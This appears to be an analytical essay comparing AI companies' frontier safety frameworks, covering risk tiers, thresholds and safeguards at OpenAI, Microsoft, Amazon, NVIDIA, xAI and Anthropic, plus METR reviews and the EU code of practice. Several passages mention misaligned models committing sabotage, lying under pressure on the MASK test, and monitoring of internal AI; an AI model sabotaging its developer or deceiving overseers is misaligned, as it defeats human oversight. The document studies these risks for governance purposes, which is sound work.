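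The first release to depend on the new rule was ChatGPT agent, a tool that browses websites and carries out tasks for a user, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI said in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to treat it as High and activate the safeguards as a precaution. It gave the same reasoning in the *GPT-5* system card for that model's more deliberate "thinking" version.

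Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 4 similarly two months earlier, but its policy required the stronger safeguards when the company could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Version 2 has no equivalent rule, so OpenAI's caution was voluntary. Under the Beta, an outsider would have expected two scores for ChatGPT agent, High before mitigation and Medium or lower after it. Under version 2, the public sees a High model on sale, which sounds more alarming, and has to read the account of the safeguards to learn whether the alarm is justified.

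Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's clause is narrower. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, but only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Gary Marcus, a longtime OpenAI critic, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom. Stein-Perlman thought the clause was good because it might make OpenAI more willing to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, but didn't trust OpenAI to keep them more protective than the rival's. Anthropic had adopted a similar clause six months earlier.

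### What the lower levels showed outsiders

Low and Medium could still have been useful without triggering any duty. Mowshowitz argued that they helped people think about how capable models were, on a scale from no danger to a model that nobody should train further. With Low as 1 and Critical as 4, Mowshowitz could rate an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, at about 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.8 for autonomy, and invite OpenAI to disagree. The scale also gave people a reason to ask how dangerous Medium was, and it produced an easy-to-read chart. Mowshowitz was "sad to see this go".

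OpenAI's own scorecards support the argument. They show the models moving up the scale over the eight months before the change.

| System | Date of scores | Categories at Medium, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1 (persuasion) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2 (persuasion; chemical and biological threats) |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 3 (all but cybersecurity) |
| Deep research | February 2025 | 4 |

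OpenAI rated o3-mini Low for cybersecurity. A month later, in its *Deep research System Card* (2025), it rated its tool for long research tasks Medium in every category. Under version 2, OpenAI would have reported all four systems the same way, as below High. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under the new framework, the advisory group found that the models did not reach High in any of the three categories, and the framework no longer had a label to show how far below High they were.

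Mowshowitz also gave the case for dropping Low and Medium. He argued that every model OpenAI might build is at least Low, everyone had agreed that Medium models could be released, and any decent model would by now score Medium, so there was little reason to keep distinguishing the two. The scorecards support this argument, since by February 2025 they could not show any further increase until a model reached High. A level that triggers no requirements also doesn't directly protect anyone. OpenAI still publishes its test results for each tracked category, so readers willing to study them can compare models without the labels.

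The reply is right about duties but weaker on early warning. Five months after rating deep research Medium in every category, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Models had only just reached Medium in every category, which was informative to outsiders, and dividing that level would have been more useful than deleting it. Version 2 does provide some early warning, since OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold. But it sets no safety margin below High, and Stein-Perlman noted that it hardly mentions forecasting, which the Beta had stressed. OpenAI itself says any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a good reason to have a margin.

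Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) criticized the change more sharply in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They rated how strongly passages of the framework push OpenAI's decision-makers towards an action, on a scale that includes allowing, encouraging, requesting and demanding it. They concluded that OpenAI encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities by deleting the two levels, and they called for safeguards to apply at a lower threshold.

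The first part of this is doubtful. The Beta already let OpenAI release Medium models without requiring added safeguards, and OpenAI had released o1 with a Medium rating, so deleting the level gave it no new permission. The call for a lower trigger is separate, and would mean creating a level below High that requires added safeguards, which restoring the old Medium level would not do. Whether such a level is worthwhile depends on how much harm a model just below High can do, which Coggins and colleagues did not try to measure.

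### How good the safeguards must be

With the second score gone, much depends on the words "sufficiently minimize". Stein-Perlman called the High standard "super vague", since anyone would want risk sufficiently minimized at any level of danger. OpenAI listed sensible kinds of safeguards and ways to test them, but did not state how sure it must be that they work. For Juniper, it could have required that the safeguards withstand a skilled tester for a month, or that they let through no more than one attacker in a thousand. The advisory group has to decide for each release whether to set such a threshold and what it should be.

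The thresholds have the same problem. Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI does not say whether a model reaches High in biology by enabling 0.01 percent of novices to create a threat or only by enabling all of them. In cybersecurity, High depends on a model automating attacks, but a model might make human hackers far more productive well before it can work alone. Stein-Perlman credited OpenAI with one real addition, safeguards against a misaligned model inside the company, but noted that only the cyber category clearly triggers them.

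In practice, a model crosses a threshold only when OpenAI's tests detect it, so the strength of the tests matters as much as the wording of the thresholds. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests on fine-tuned models, Goldman and Kahn reported. The Beta had promised to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. A model that would show a dangerous ability after further training can now stay below High for longer than the Beta's rules implied. The change may matter less in practice, because OpenAI had never followed that part of the Beta, according to Stein-Perlman. Adler was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

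Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. Her concern fits persuasion, where OpenAI's models had reached Medium and the company then dropped the duties attached to High and Critical. It fits the deletion of Medium less well, since OpenAI kept the High and Critical thresholds above it.

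Version 2 also weakened OpenAI's written commitment to outside checks. The Beta had promised that independent third parties would audit the scorecard tests. Under version 2, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it decides that a release warrants it and suitable ones are available. Stein-Perlman called the new wording "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored the old promise.

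## 2025: Tier counts at Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and other developers

In August 2024 METR had three safety frameworks to compare, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 it was comparing twelve (METR, 2025). Besides Meta's, the new ones came from Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, the Emirati technology group G42, the coding start-up Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver and the Canadian developer Cohere. Microsoft uses a scale of four levels and NVIDIA a scale of five. Amazon, G42 and Magic set one threshold in each domain, while xAI, Naver and Cohere publish no capability levels.

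The table uses each company's latest version. For G42, Magic, Naver and Cohere it follows the comparison that METR published in December 2025.

| Developer | Version | Domains | Named levels in each domain | Operative levels in each domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 5: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattack; advanced autonomy; loss of control; harmful manipulation | 4 in the first three domains, none in the other two | 2 in the first three, none in the other two |
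| Amazon | February 2025 | 3: CBRN weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | June 2026 | 4: CBRN weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation | None published | None published |
| NVIDIA | August 2025 | One scale for the whole model | 5 | 3 |
| G42 | By March 2025 | 2: biological threats; cyberattack | 1 threshold | 1 |
| Magic | By March 2025 | 4: cyberattack; AI research; self-replication; biological weapons | 1 threshold | 1 |
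| Naver | By March 2025 | 2: loss of control; misuse | None | None |
| Cohere | By March 2025 | 2: malicious use; harmful outputs | None | None |

Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA do not explain why they chose their number of tiers. Microsoft comes closest, saying its levels help it apply proportionate mitigations, but three or five levels would also do that.

### Microsoft's four levels

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sorts models into Low, Medium, High and Critical, the labels OpenAI used until April 2025. The first version, which Microsoft published in February 2025, used the same four tiers.

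| Level | CBRN weapons | Advanced autonomy | Release | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No answer, or only public information | A few basic tasks, such as coding that takes a person under an hour | Ordinary company rules | Baseline |
| Medium | Some help to a PhD-level expert with a known threat | Tasks that take a person a few hours, with human help when things go wrong | Ordinary company rules | Baseline |
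| High | Real help to an expert with a new threat, or to someone with a scientific education with a known one | Several days' general work, or most coding at expert level | Further review and mitigations | Withstands most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| Critical | Real help to an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or much lower barriers for an unskilled person with a known one | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the labour cost | Further review and mitigations | The highest level, not yet fully specified |

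To assign a model to a risk tier, Microsoft first screens it on general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 percent, because a test that every strong model passes can't distinguish the strongest. It repeats the screening at several points in training and at least every six months. If a model shows frontier abilities, it gets a deeper assessment. Testers fine-tune it or give it extra tools to bring out its full ability, then score it in each domain.

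If any score is High or Critical, Microsoft adds safeguards and tests again, and it may release the model only once every score is Low or Medium. If it cannot lower the scores that far, it pauses development and deployment. This is essentially OpenAI's 2023 release rule, including the second score, after safeguards, that OpenAI later called flawed. The same objection applies to Microsoft's rule.

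Microsoft adds no requirements when a model moves from Low to Medium, which is the highest score at which a model can ship. Critical differs from High only in security, where Microsoft lists what the requirements "will likely include", such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave. Critical therefore counts as an operative level, but barely. OpenAI's Critical is much stronger because it stops development by default.

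Microsoft may also rate a model by its marginal risk over what is already available, so a model rated High might drop to Medium if a rival published the weights of an equally capable one.

In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of capabilities, which grew from three domains to five. Microsoft says it will rate every listed capability from Low to Critical, but it defines no levels for the two new ones in its appendix, where it says research is under way. The number of thresholds therefore stayed at nine.

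### Amazon's single threshold

Amazon sets one "Critical Capability Threshold" in each of three domains:

- **CBRN weapons:** the model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.
- **Cyberattack:** the model lets a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of the field, discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
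- **AI research:** the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

When tests show that a model has reached one of these, the testing team reports it to the senior vice-president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders approve a plan of safeguards. Staff then test the safeguards, and the leaders decide whether to release the model. If the safeguards fail, Amazon delays the release until it has better ones.

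This design is attractive because testers have only one question to answer in each domain, but its three thresholds differ in severity. Amazon's weapons threshold is close to OpenAI's High, while its AI research threshold, full automation, is close to OpenAI's Critical. A model that made Amazon's researchers five times as productive would not trigger any threshold. A second level would give the kind of warning that Google DeepMind had with its research threshold, which was set at a doubling of the rate of progress.

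Amazon's research threshold has another weakness, unrelated to the tier count. A model that automates AI research is dangerous mostly inside the company that owns it. Amazon has promised not to release such a model publicly without safeguards, and it would have to tighten security around the model, which helps against theft. But it has not promised to stop using the model or training its successor, and METR does not list Amazon among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

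### NVIDIA's risk scores

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's system for rating products of every kind, from shop cameras to language models. The system gives each product a model risk score from MR1 to MR5 for what it is used for, what it can do and how independently it acts. The highest of these three scores becomes the overall score.

At MR1 and MR2, engineers document their test results. At MR3 they must also document mitigations and review them periodically. MR4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit, and MR5 requires approval from an independent committee. That makes three operative levels, more than any of the other seven companies has. Only one applies to frontier models, because NVIDIA puts them all at MR5, so a model that can barely help a chemistry student would get the same score as one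 that can design a new pathogen.

The detailed assessment does separate them, in principle. It gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

*risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)*

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for hazards that last longer, arrive faster or are harder to detect or predict. NVIDIA then scores the hazard again with controls in place. In its example, a disinformation hazard falls from 49 to 5 after engineers block toxic prompts, limit the rate of use and watermark the output. (The published factors can't actually multiply to 49. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64.)

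This method suits ordinary product faults much better than catastrophes, because it has no term for how many people are harmed. A chatbot's frequent rudeness to users has a high frequency (4), is brief but immediate (0.5 + 2), and is easy to detect but random (0.5 + 2), so it scores 25. A biological attack that the model made possible might be very unlikely (1), permanent and immediate (2 + 2), and hard to detect and random (1 + 2), so it would score 12, less than half as much as the rudeness.

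NVIDIA warns that the exact size of a single score "does not provide much insight" and that comparing scores is more useful, but the comparison goes wrong here. NVIDIA also does not publish a score above which it must withhold a model, though METR lists it among the companies with conditions for halting development.

Simkin and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models, which they defined as general-purpose models more capable than any in existence. In June 2026 the company released a language model that NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B* (2026) describes as "frontier-scale". Both statements can be true, because a very large model need not be the most capable. But under Simkin and colleagues' definition, a company that stays a few months behind the leaders never has a frontier model, however dangerous its models become.

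### xAI's pass marks, and their removal

In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) promised "quantitative thresholds" for two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. In the December 2025 version, xAI (2025) set one threshold for each. For malicious use, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from an internal set on biology and chemistry. For loss of control, it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie.

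Unlike almost every threshold in other companies' frameworks, these marks left little room for argument about whether a model had met them. But they measured behaviour with safeguards in place, so a model could become far better at designing pathogens without getting any closer to the limit, as long as it kept refusing harmful requests.

The limit for weapons questions was also loose. If each restricted question had an independent 5 percent chance of an answer, someone who asked 20 would get at least one answer about 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real refusals aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

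The honesty threshold drew more criticism. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post from two weeks after the August version, said that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". This criticism is persuasive. A model that lies when pressed is a worry, but a model could pass MASK easily and still sabotage its developer's work. The threshold also tolerates lying in 49 percent of cases, which would be weak even if the test were the right one.

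xAI removed both marks from the version of 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk, but it does not publish the tiers. In December xAI had reported that its models were below a human professional at cyberattack, and it relied on basic refusals for that risk. By June it thought frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift". That description would put a model at or near a threshold in several other frameworks, but the public can't tell what follows from it in xAI's.

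The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published the next month, ranked xAI seventh, down from fourth, and gave it a failing grade, though the index covers much more than xAI's framework.

### Agreement on one line

METR found that all twelve companies commit to safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updating their policies. Eleven commit to protecting model weights. Nine have capability thresholds, and nine have conditions for holding back a release. METR counts xAI among the nine with thresholds, although xAI's pass marks were for refusals and honesty.

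The companies' biology thresholds are more alike than their tier counts suggest. The Frontier Model Forum found that published frameworks typically contain slight variations on the same threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. This is Amazon's only weapons threshold, and it is part of G42's and Magic's thresholds and of Microsoft's High tier. The different counts therefore mostly reflect how many other thresholds each company sets above or below this one. Microsoft, for example, sets one above and one below.

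Some of what companies call thresholds are not risk tiers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks typically use two kinds of threshold in sequence. The first is an ability that triggers closer scrutiny, and the second is a test of whether safeguards have made release or further training acceptable. Amazon uses both kinds but has only one level of danger per domain.

Neither METR nor the Forum recommends a number of levels. The Forum says that some companies use graded thresholds, such as medium, high and critical, based on how useful the model is to an attacker, but it does not call this better than a single threshold.

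In an outside assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Cohere has no capability thresholds, but the criteria also cover governance, risk analysis and other areas, so its low score can't be attributed to the missing thresholds.

### The EU's unreached tier

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which concerns only providers of the most advanced models, puts the strongest outside pressure on the number of tiers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

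Measure 4.1, as METR quotes it, requires "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model" for each risk the company identifies. Companies may also consider risk estimates or a model's tendencies when they define the tiers. The measure partly restores the promise to define the next level in advance, which Anthropic had dropped in March 2025.

Amazon's single weapons threshold satisfies the rule until an Amazon model reaches it, when Amazon would need a second. Microsoft would need a fifth level if one of its models reached Critical. Microsoft's lack of levels for loss of control and harmful manipulation already looks like a gap, because METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the code, includes both among the four risks it always selects for analysis. xAI may have suitable tiers that it keeps private.

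In METR's template, for example, the weapons tier covers models that significantly help non-experts to cause more than 100 deaths. The template compares models against the test results of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, three models that their developers had treated as possibly that dangerous. A company that has determined that its models already reach this tier needs another, and METR suggests one for models that raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme.

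Much depends on what "reached" means. Anthropic and OpenAI had applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that their models had crossed the threshold. A company in that position could argue that its model has not reached the existing tier. Under METR's template, a model with similar results is presumed to have reached it unless later evidence shows otherwise.

The quoted passage also does not specify how far away the unreached tier may be. A company could comply with one very distant tier, such as full automation of AI research, with no warning tier below it. The code therefore makes it harder for companies to run out of tiers at the top, but does little to make them add lower ones.

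## February to July 2026: Anthropic stops defining future safety levels

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026 and stopped describing the safety levels that future models would need. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) uses AI Safety Levels only as names for protections that Anthropic already has in place, such as ASL-3. ASL-4, which every earlier version mentioned but none finished, is no longer among the requirements. Four smaller revisions followed, ending with version 3.4 on 8 July, which was still in force in November.

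For more dangerous models, Anthropic now has a table of four capability thresholds. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions, and what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep the risk low. It promises to promote the industry-wide recommendations but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

Two new kinds of document support the table. Anthropic writes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the remaining risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explaining whether the benefits justify that risk. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments.

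### The four thresholds

These are the thresholds as they stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should be able to argue | Does Anthropic expect to manage that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, without a guarantee |
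| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon: the model can stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply protections as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | The same, for well-resourced attackers too, probably with security near RAND's SL4 | It does not say |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on the model, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe the model's abilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports | The model will not commit such sabotage | Yes, without a guarantee |
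| Automated research: models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI is doubling the pace of progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, assess alignment, improve jailbreak testing, and publish Risk Reports with outside review | No user, thief or insider, up to the chief executive, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves | It expects only to lead the industry |

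Version 2.2 had paired its thresholds with standards such as ASL-3. Under the new recommendations, a developer must instead "make a strong argument" that its model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The recommendations mention specific controls only as things the argument will probably need.

Suppose two developers have equally capable models that have reached the threshold for known weapons. One filters every conversation and shows that hired testers spent months failing to bypass the filters. The other sells only to vetted laboratories and shows that it would quickly notice misuse. Both could have a strong argument, although their controls have little in common.

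Requiring a strong argument can also make what developers must do increase gradually with the danger, whereas the old levels could increase it only in steps. For sabotage, Anthropic accepts that the first argument may be fairly simple and rest on the model's lack of ability. As that claim becomes harder to defend, the developer would need to add monitoring, limits on what the model can access, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive.

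The weakness is that somebody has to judge the argument. Anthropic would like regulators or other outside bodies to do this, but until they do, each developer judges its own argument. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good one.

### Still four thresholds

Version 2.2 also had four thresholds. Anthropic kept its two weapons thresholds but removed radiological and nuclear weapons from them. It dropped AI R&D-4 (the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job) and kept a form of AI R&D-5 (the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development). It also added a threshold for sabotage.

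| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 4 (weapons 2, AI research 2) | 4 (weapons 2, sabotage 1, AI research 1) |
| Safeguard level named for future models | ASL-4, unwritten | None |
| Operative levels | 2 (weapons 1, AI research 1) | 3 (weapons 2, AI research 1) |

The number of operative levels rises because Anthropic has now written a duty for the upper weapons threshold. The sabotage threshold doesn't count as an operative level, since Risk Reports must cover sabotage whether or not a model has reached the threshold.

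The new policy is looser than the old one, although it looks stricter by this count. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have held back a model at either upper threshold until the company had written and met ASL-4. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither applies if even one competitor has such a model and cannot show that the risk is contained.

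### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic objects that a specific list of controls for future levels is "overly rigid". Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, adds in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal account, that lists make sense where developers know roughly what belongs on them. Karnofsky thinks this is at least moderately true of ASL-3, which Anthropic has built, and much less true of anything higher.

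Another reason is that tests could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it explained that it had once hoped to respond to each threshold by applying its own safeguards and using the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high.

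Anthropic looked for better evidence and supported a large randomised laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such a long study ends. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite the trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

AI research had the same problem, as Anthropic's hesitant verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 had shown two weeks before the rewrite. When Anthropic launched the previous model, it had already promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on a subjective judgment about the threshold.

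Anthropic's remaining reason was that the higher levels might be impossible to meet without collective action, although it had managed ASL-3 alone without undue burden. In its view, if one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also considered the political climate hostile to regulation, so it did not expect governments to impose the same requirements on all developers.

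To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". The example slightly overstates the difficulty, because Anthropic itself recommends something nearer SL4. But Karnofsky saw no plausible way to make models robust against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development or nearly doing so. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 in that time.

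Karnofsky also said that when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, there was "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to find that it hadn't, because declaring that it had could have forced a pause. Karnofsky had felt this pressure but did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Anthropic could have avoided the pressure by writing easy requirements for ASL-4, but said it rejected this option because it would undermine the policy's purpose.

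### One threshold, three wordings

Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous thresholds did not end with version 3.0. It has since rewritten the automated-research threshold twice.

| Version | When a developer has reached the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI is plausibly a main reason why progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
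| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, and the trend must be likely to lead to still faster progress |

Anthropic made the April change because readers could take the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity. That is a lower bar than doubling the rate of progress, which also depends on other things, such as computing power. In Anthropic's example, the usual gain is 9-fold a year, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year.

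The July change dealt with a different case, in which AI tools only prevent a slowdown. Suppose progress has been ninefold a year and a chip shortage would cut it to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the tools, since two years of threefold progress also make ninefold, but it is no faster than before. Version 3.1 could be read as saying that this meets the threshold. Under version 3.4 it does not, because progress would have to reach 81-fold a year.

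The July wording is closer to Anthropic's stated aim of catching the start of dramatic self-improvement, but it makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic also revised the threshold for new weapons in version 3.3 (May 2026). The February version covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team cause damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the May version, a model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but damage on the scale of COVID-19 is enough. The threshold now requires more ability but less harm, so it is hard to tell whether a model would reach it sooner than before.

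### Whether the reasons support the change

The objection to rigid lists explains the change least well, because the rigid part of the old policy was the duty to stop. ASL-4 never had a list, and the new recommendations, which mention SL4, are if anything more specific.

The old policy had a rule for ambiguous results, which Anthropic used to put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. Anthropic could protect its own model despite the ambiguity, but it could not convince others that the danger had arrived. This is a good reason not to treat a threshold as a sharp boundary or crossing it as proof, and perhaps a good reason not to pause over a doubtful result.

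The cost argument is about whether a requirement should bind one company when its rivals can ignore it, so it is equally strong whether the company has one threshold or ten.

So neither ambiguity nor cost determines how many thresholds a company should have, and Anthropic ended up with the number it started with. Together they may even be reasons to have more. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that models would cross early enough to protect the public, yet late enough for a call for global action to succeed. If he is right, a company could draw two lines, a low one for its own precautions and a higher one for calling for global action. Showing that a model had crossed the higher line would still take better evidence than today's tests can provide.

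Anthropic partly accepts the case for a lower threshold. Since version 3.0, it has noted beside the automated-research threshold that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds with less demanding requirements. It had not added any by version 3.4. AI R&D-4, which Anthropic had just deleted, was an earlier threshold with less demanding requirements, although it wasn't easy to measure either. Karnofsky said that the threshold for compulsory outside review would ideally be somewhat lower, and that it was set where it was partly because there hadn't been time to refine it.

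### GovAI's assessment and other objections

Williams and Freund assessed the rewrite for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their first reaction was "rather negative" because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic had described version 2.2 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have been a credible alarm, and that Anthropic would not achieve the same effect by calling a risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justifying release anyway.

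Williams and Freund became more positive for several reasons. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the commitment had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency", which Anthropic had widened in 2024 to cover rivals with weaker safeguards. Anthropic also kept all its existing protections, and they thought it better for a company to admit its constraints than to go on making promises it won't keep.

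By one account, Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards that it could relax if rivals did less, but now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. This seems the fairest short account of the change, which has little to do with tiers.

Some of Williams and Freund's criticisms concern the thresholds. When Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4, it also dropped the requirement to make a written case about misaligned goals. Anthropic's Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis, but they don't have to include a conclusion that the risk is acceptable. Williams and Freund also noted that Anthropic didn't explain why it left out radiological and nuclear weapons or why it no longer mentions cyberattack.

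Critics asked why Anthropic did not keep the old commitment and use the escape clause if needed. Karnofsky replied that teams would then have had two conflicting plans, one based on what they could achieve and the other on what would make the risk very low. Karnofsky also expected that using the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could scrap such commitments once they became inconvenient. The worry is fair, but rewriting the commitment in advance may teach them much the same thing. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

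Williams and Freund worried that others would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. Karnofsky did not claim that the policy's wording would prevent this or force a company to write a good Risk Report. The hope is that outsiders will compare the reports and pressure companies with poor ones.

They also wanted more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals, and said that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Anthropic partly addressed the second criticism in version 3.2, published in April. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

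Williams and Freund also argued that if only governments can solve the collective problem Anthropic described, Anthropic should be pressing harder for stronger rules. A commenter on Karnofsky's post was saddened less by the weaker commitments than by what they saw as a habit of shirking responsibility on regulation. Karnofsky was disappointed at how little interest there was in adequate regulation, but thought the new policy correctly signaled to regulators that they can't leave safety to the companies. Anthropic had also promised to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder" of rules that become stricter as the risk grows.

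### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

The automated-research threshold soon tested the new policy. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI progress at the company had sped up by less than a factor of 2 (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR examined an unredacted version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The danger is the same at 1.97 as at 2, so the case supports Anthropic's complaint about sharp boundaries, although Anthropic had chosen this boundary itself.

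METR's broader estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

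On 10 November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, because the earlier statement is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

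That distinction makes it unclear which duties have begun. Version 3.4 requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic hasn't named any model that has. It had already started parts of its own plan, launching its security research projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October it completed its goal for jailbreak testing, almost three months early. To check that it had met the goal, it compared an automated system with the people who had tried to break its biological weapons filters for rewards between April and September. This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get things done, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result.

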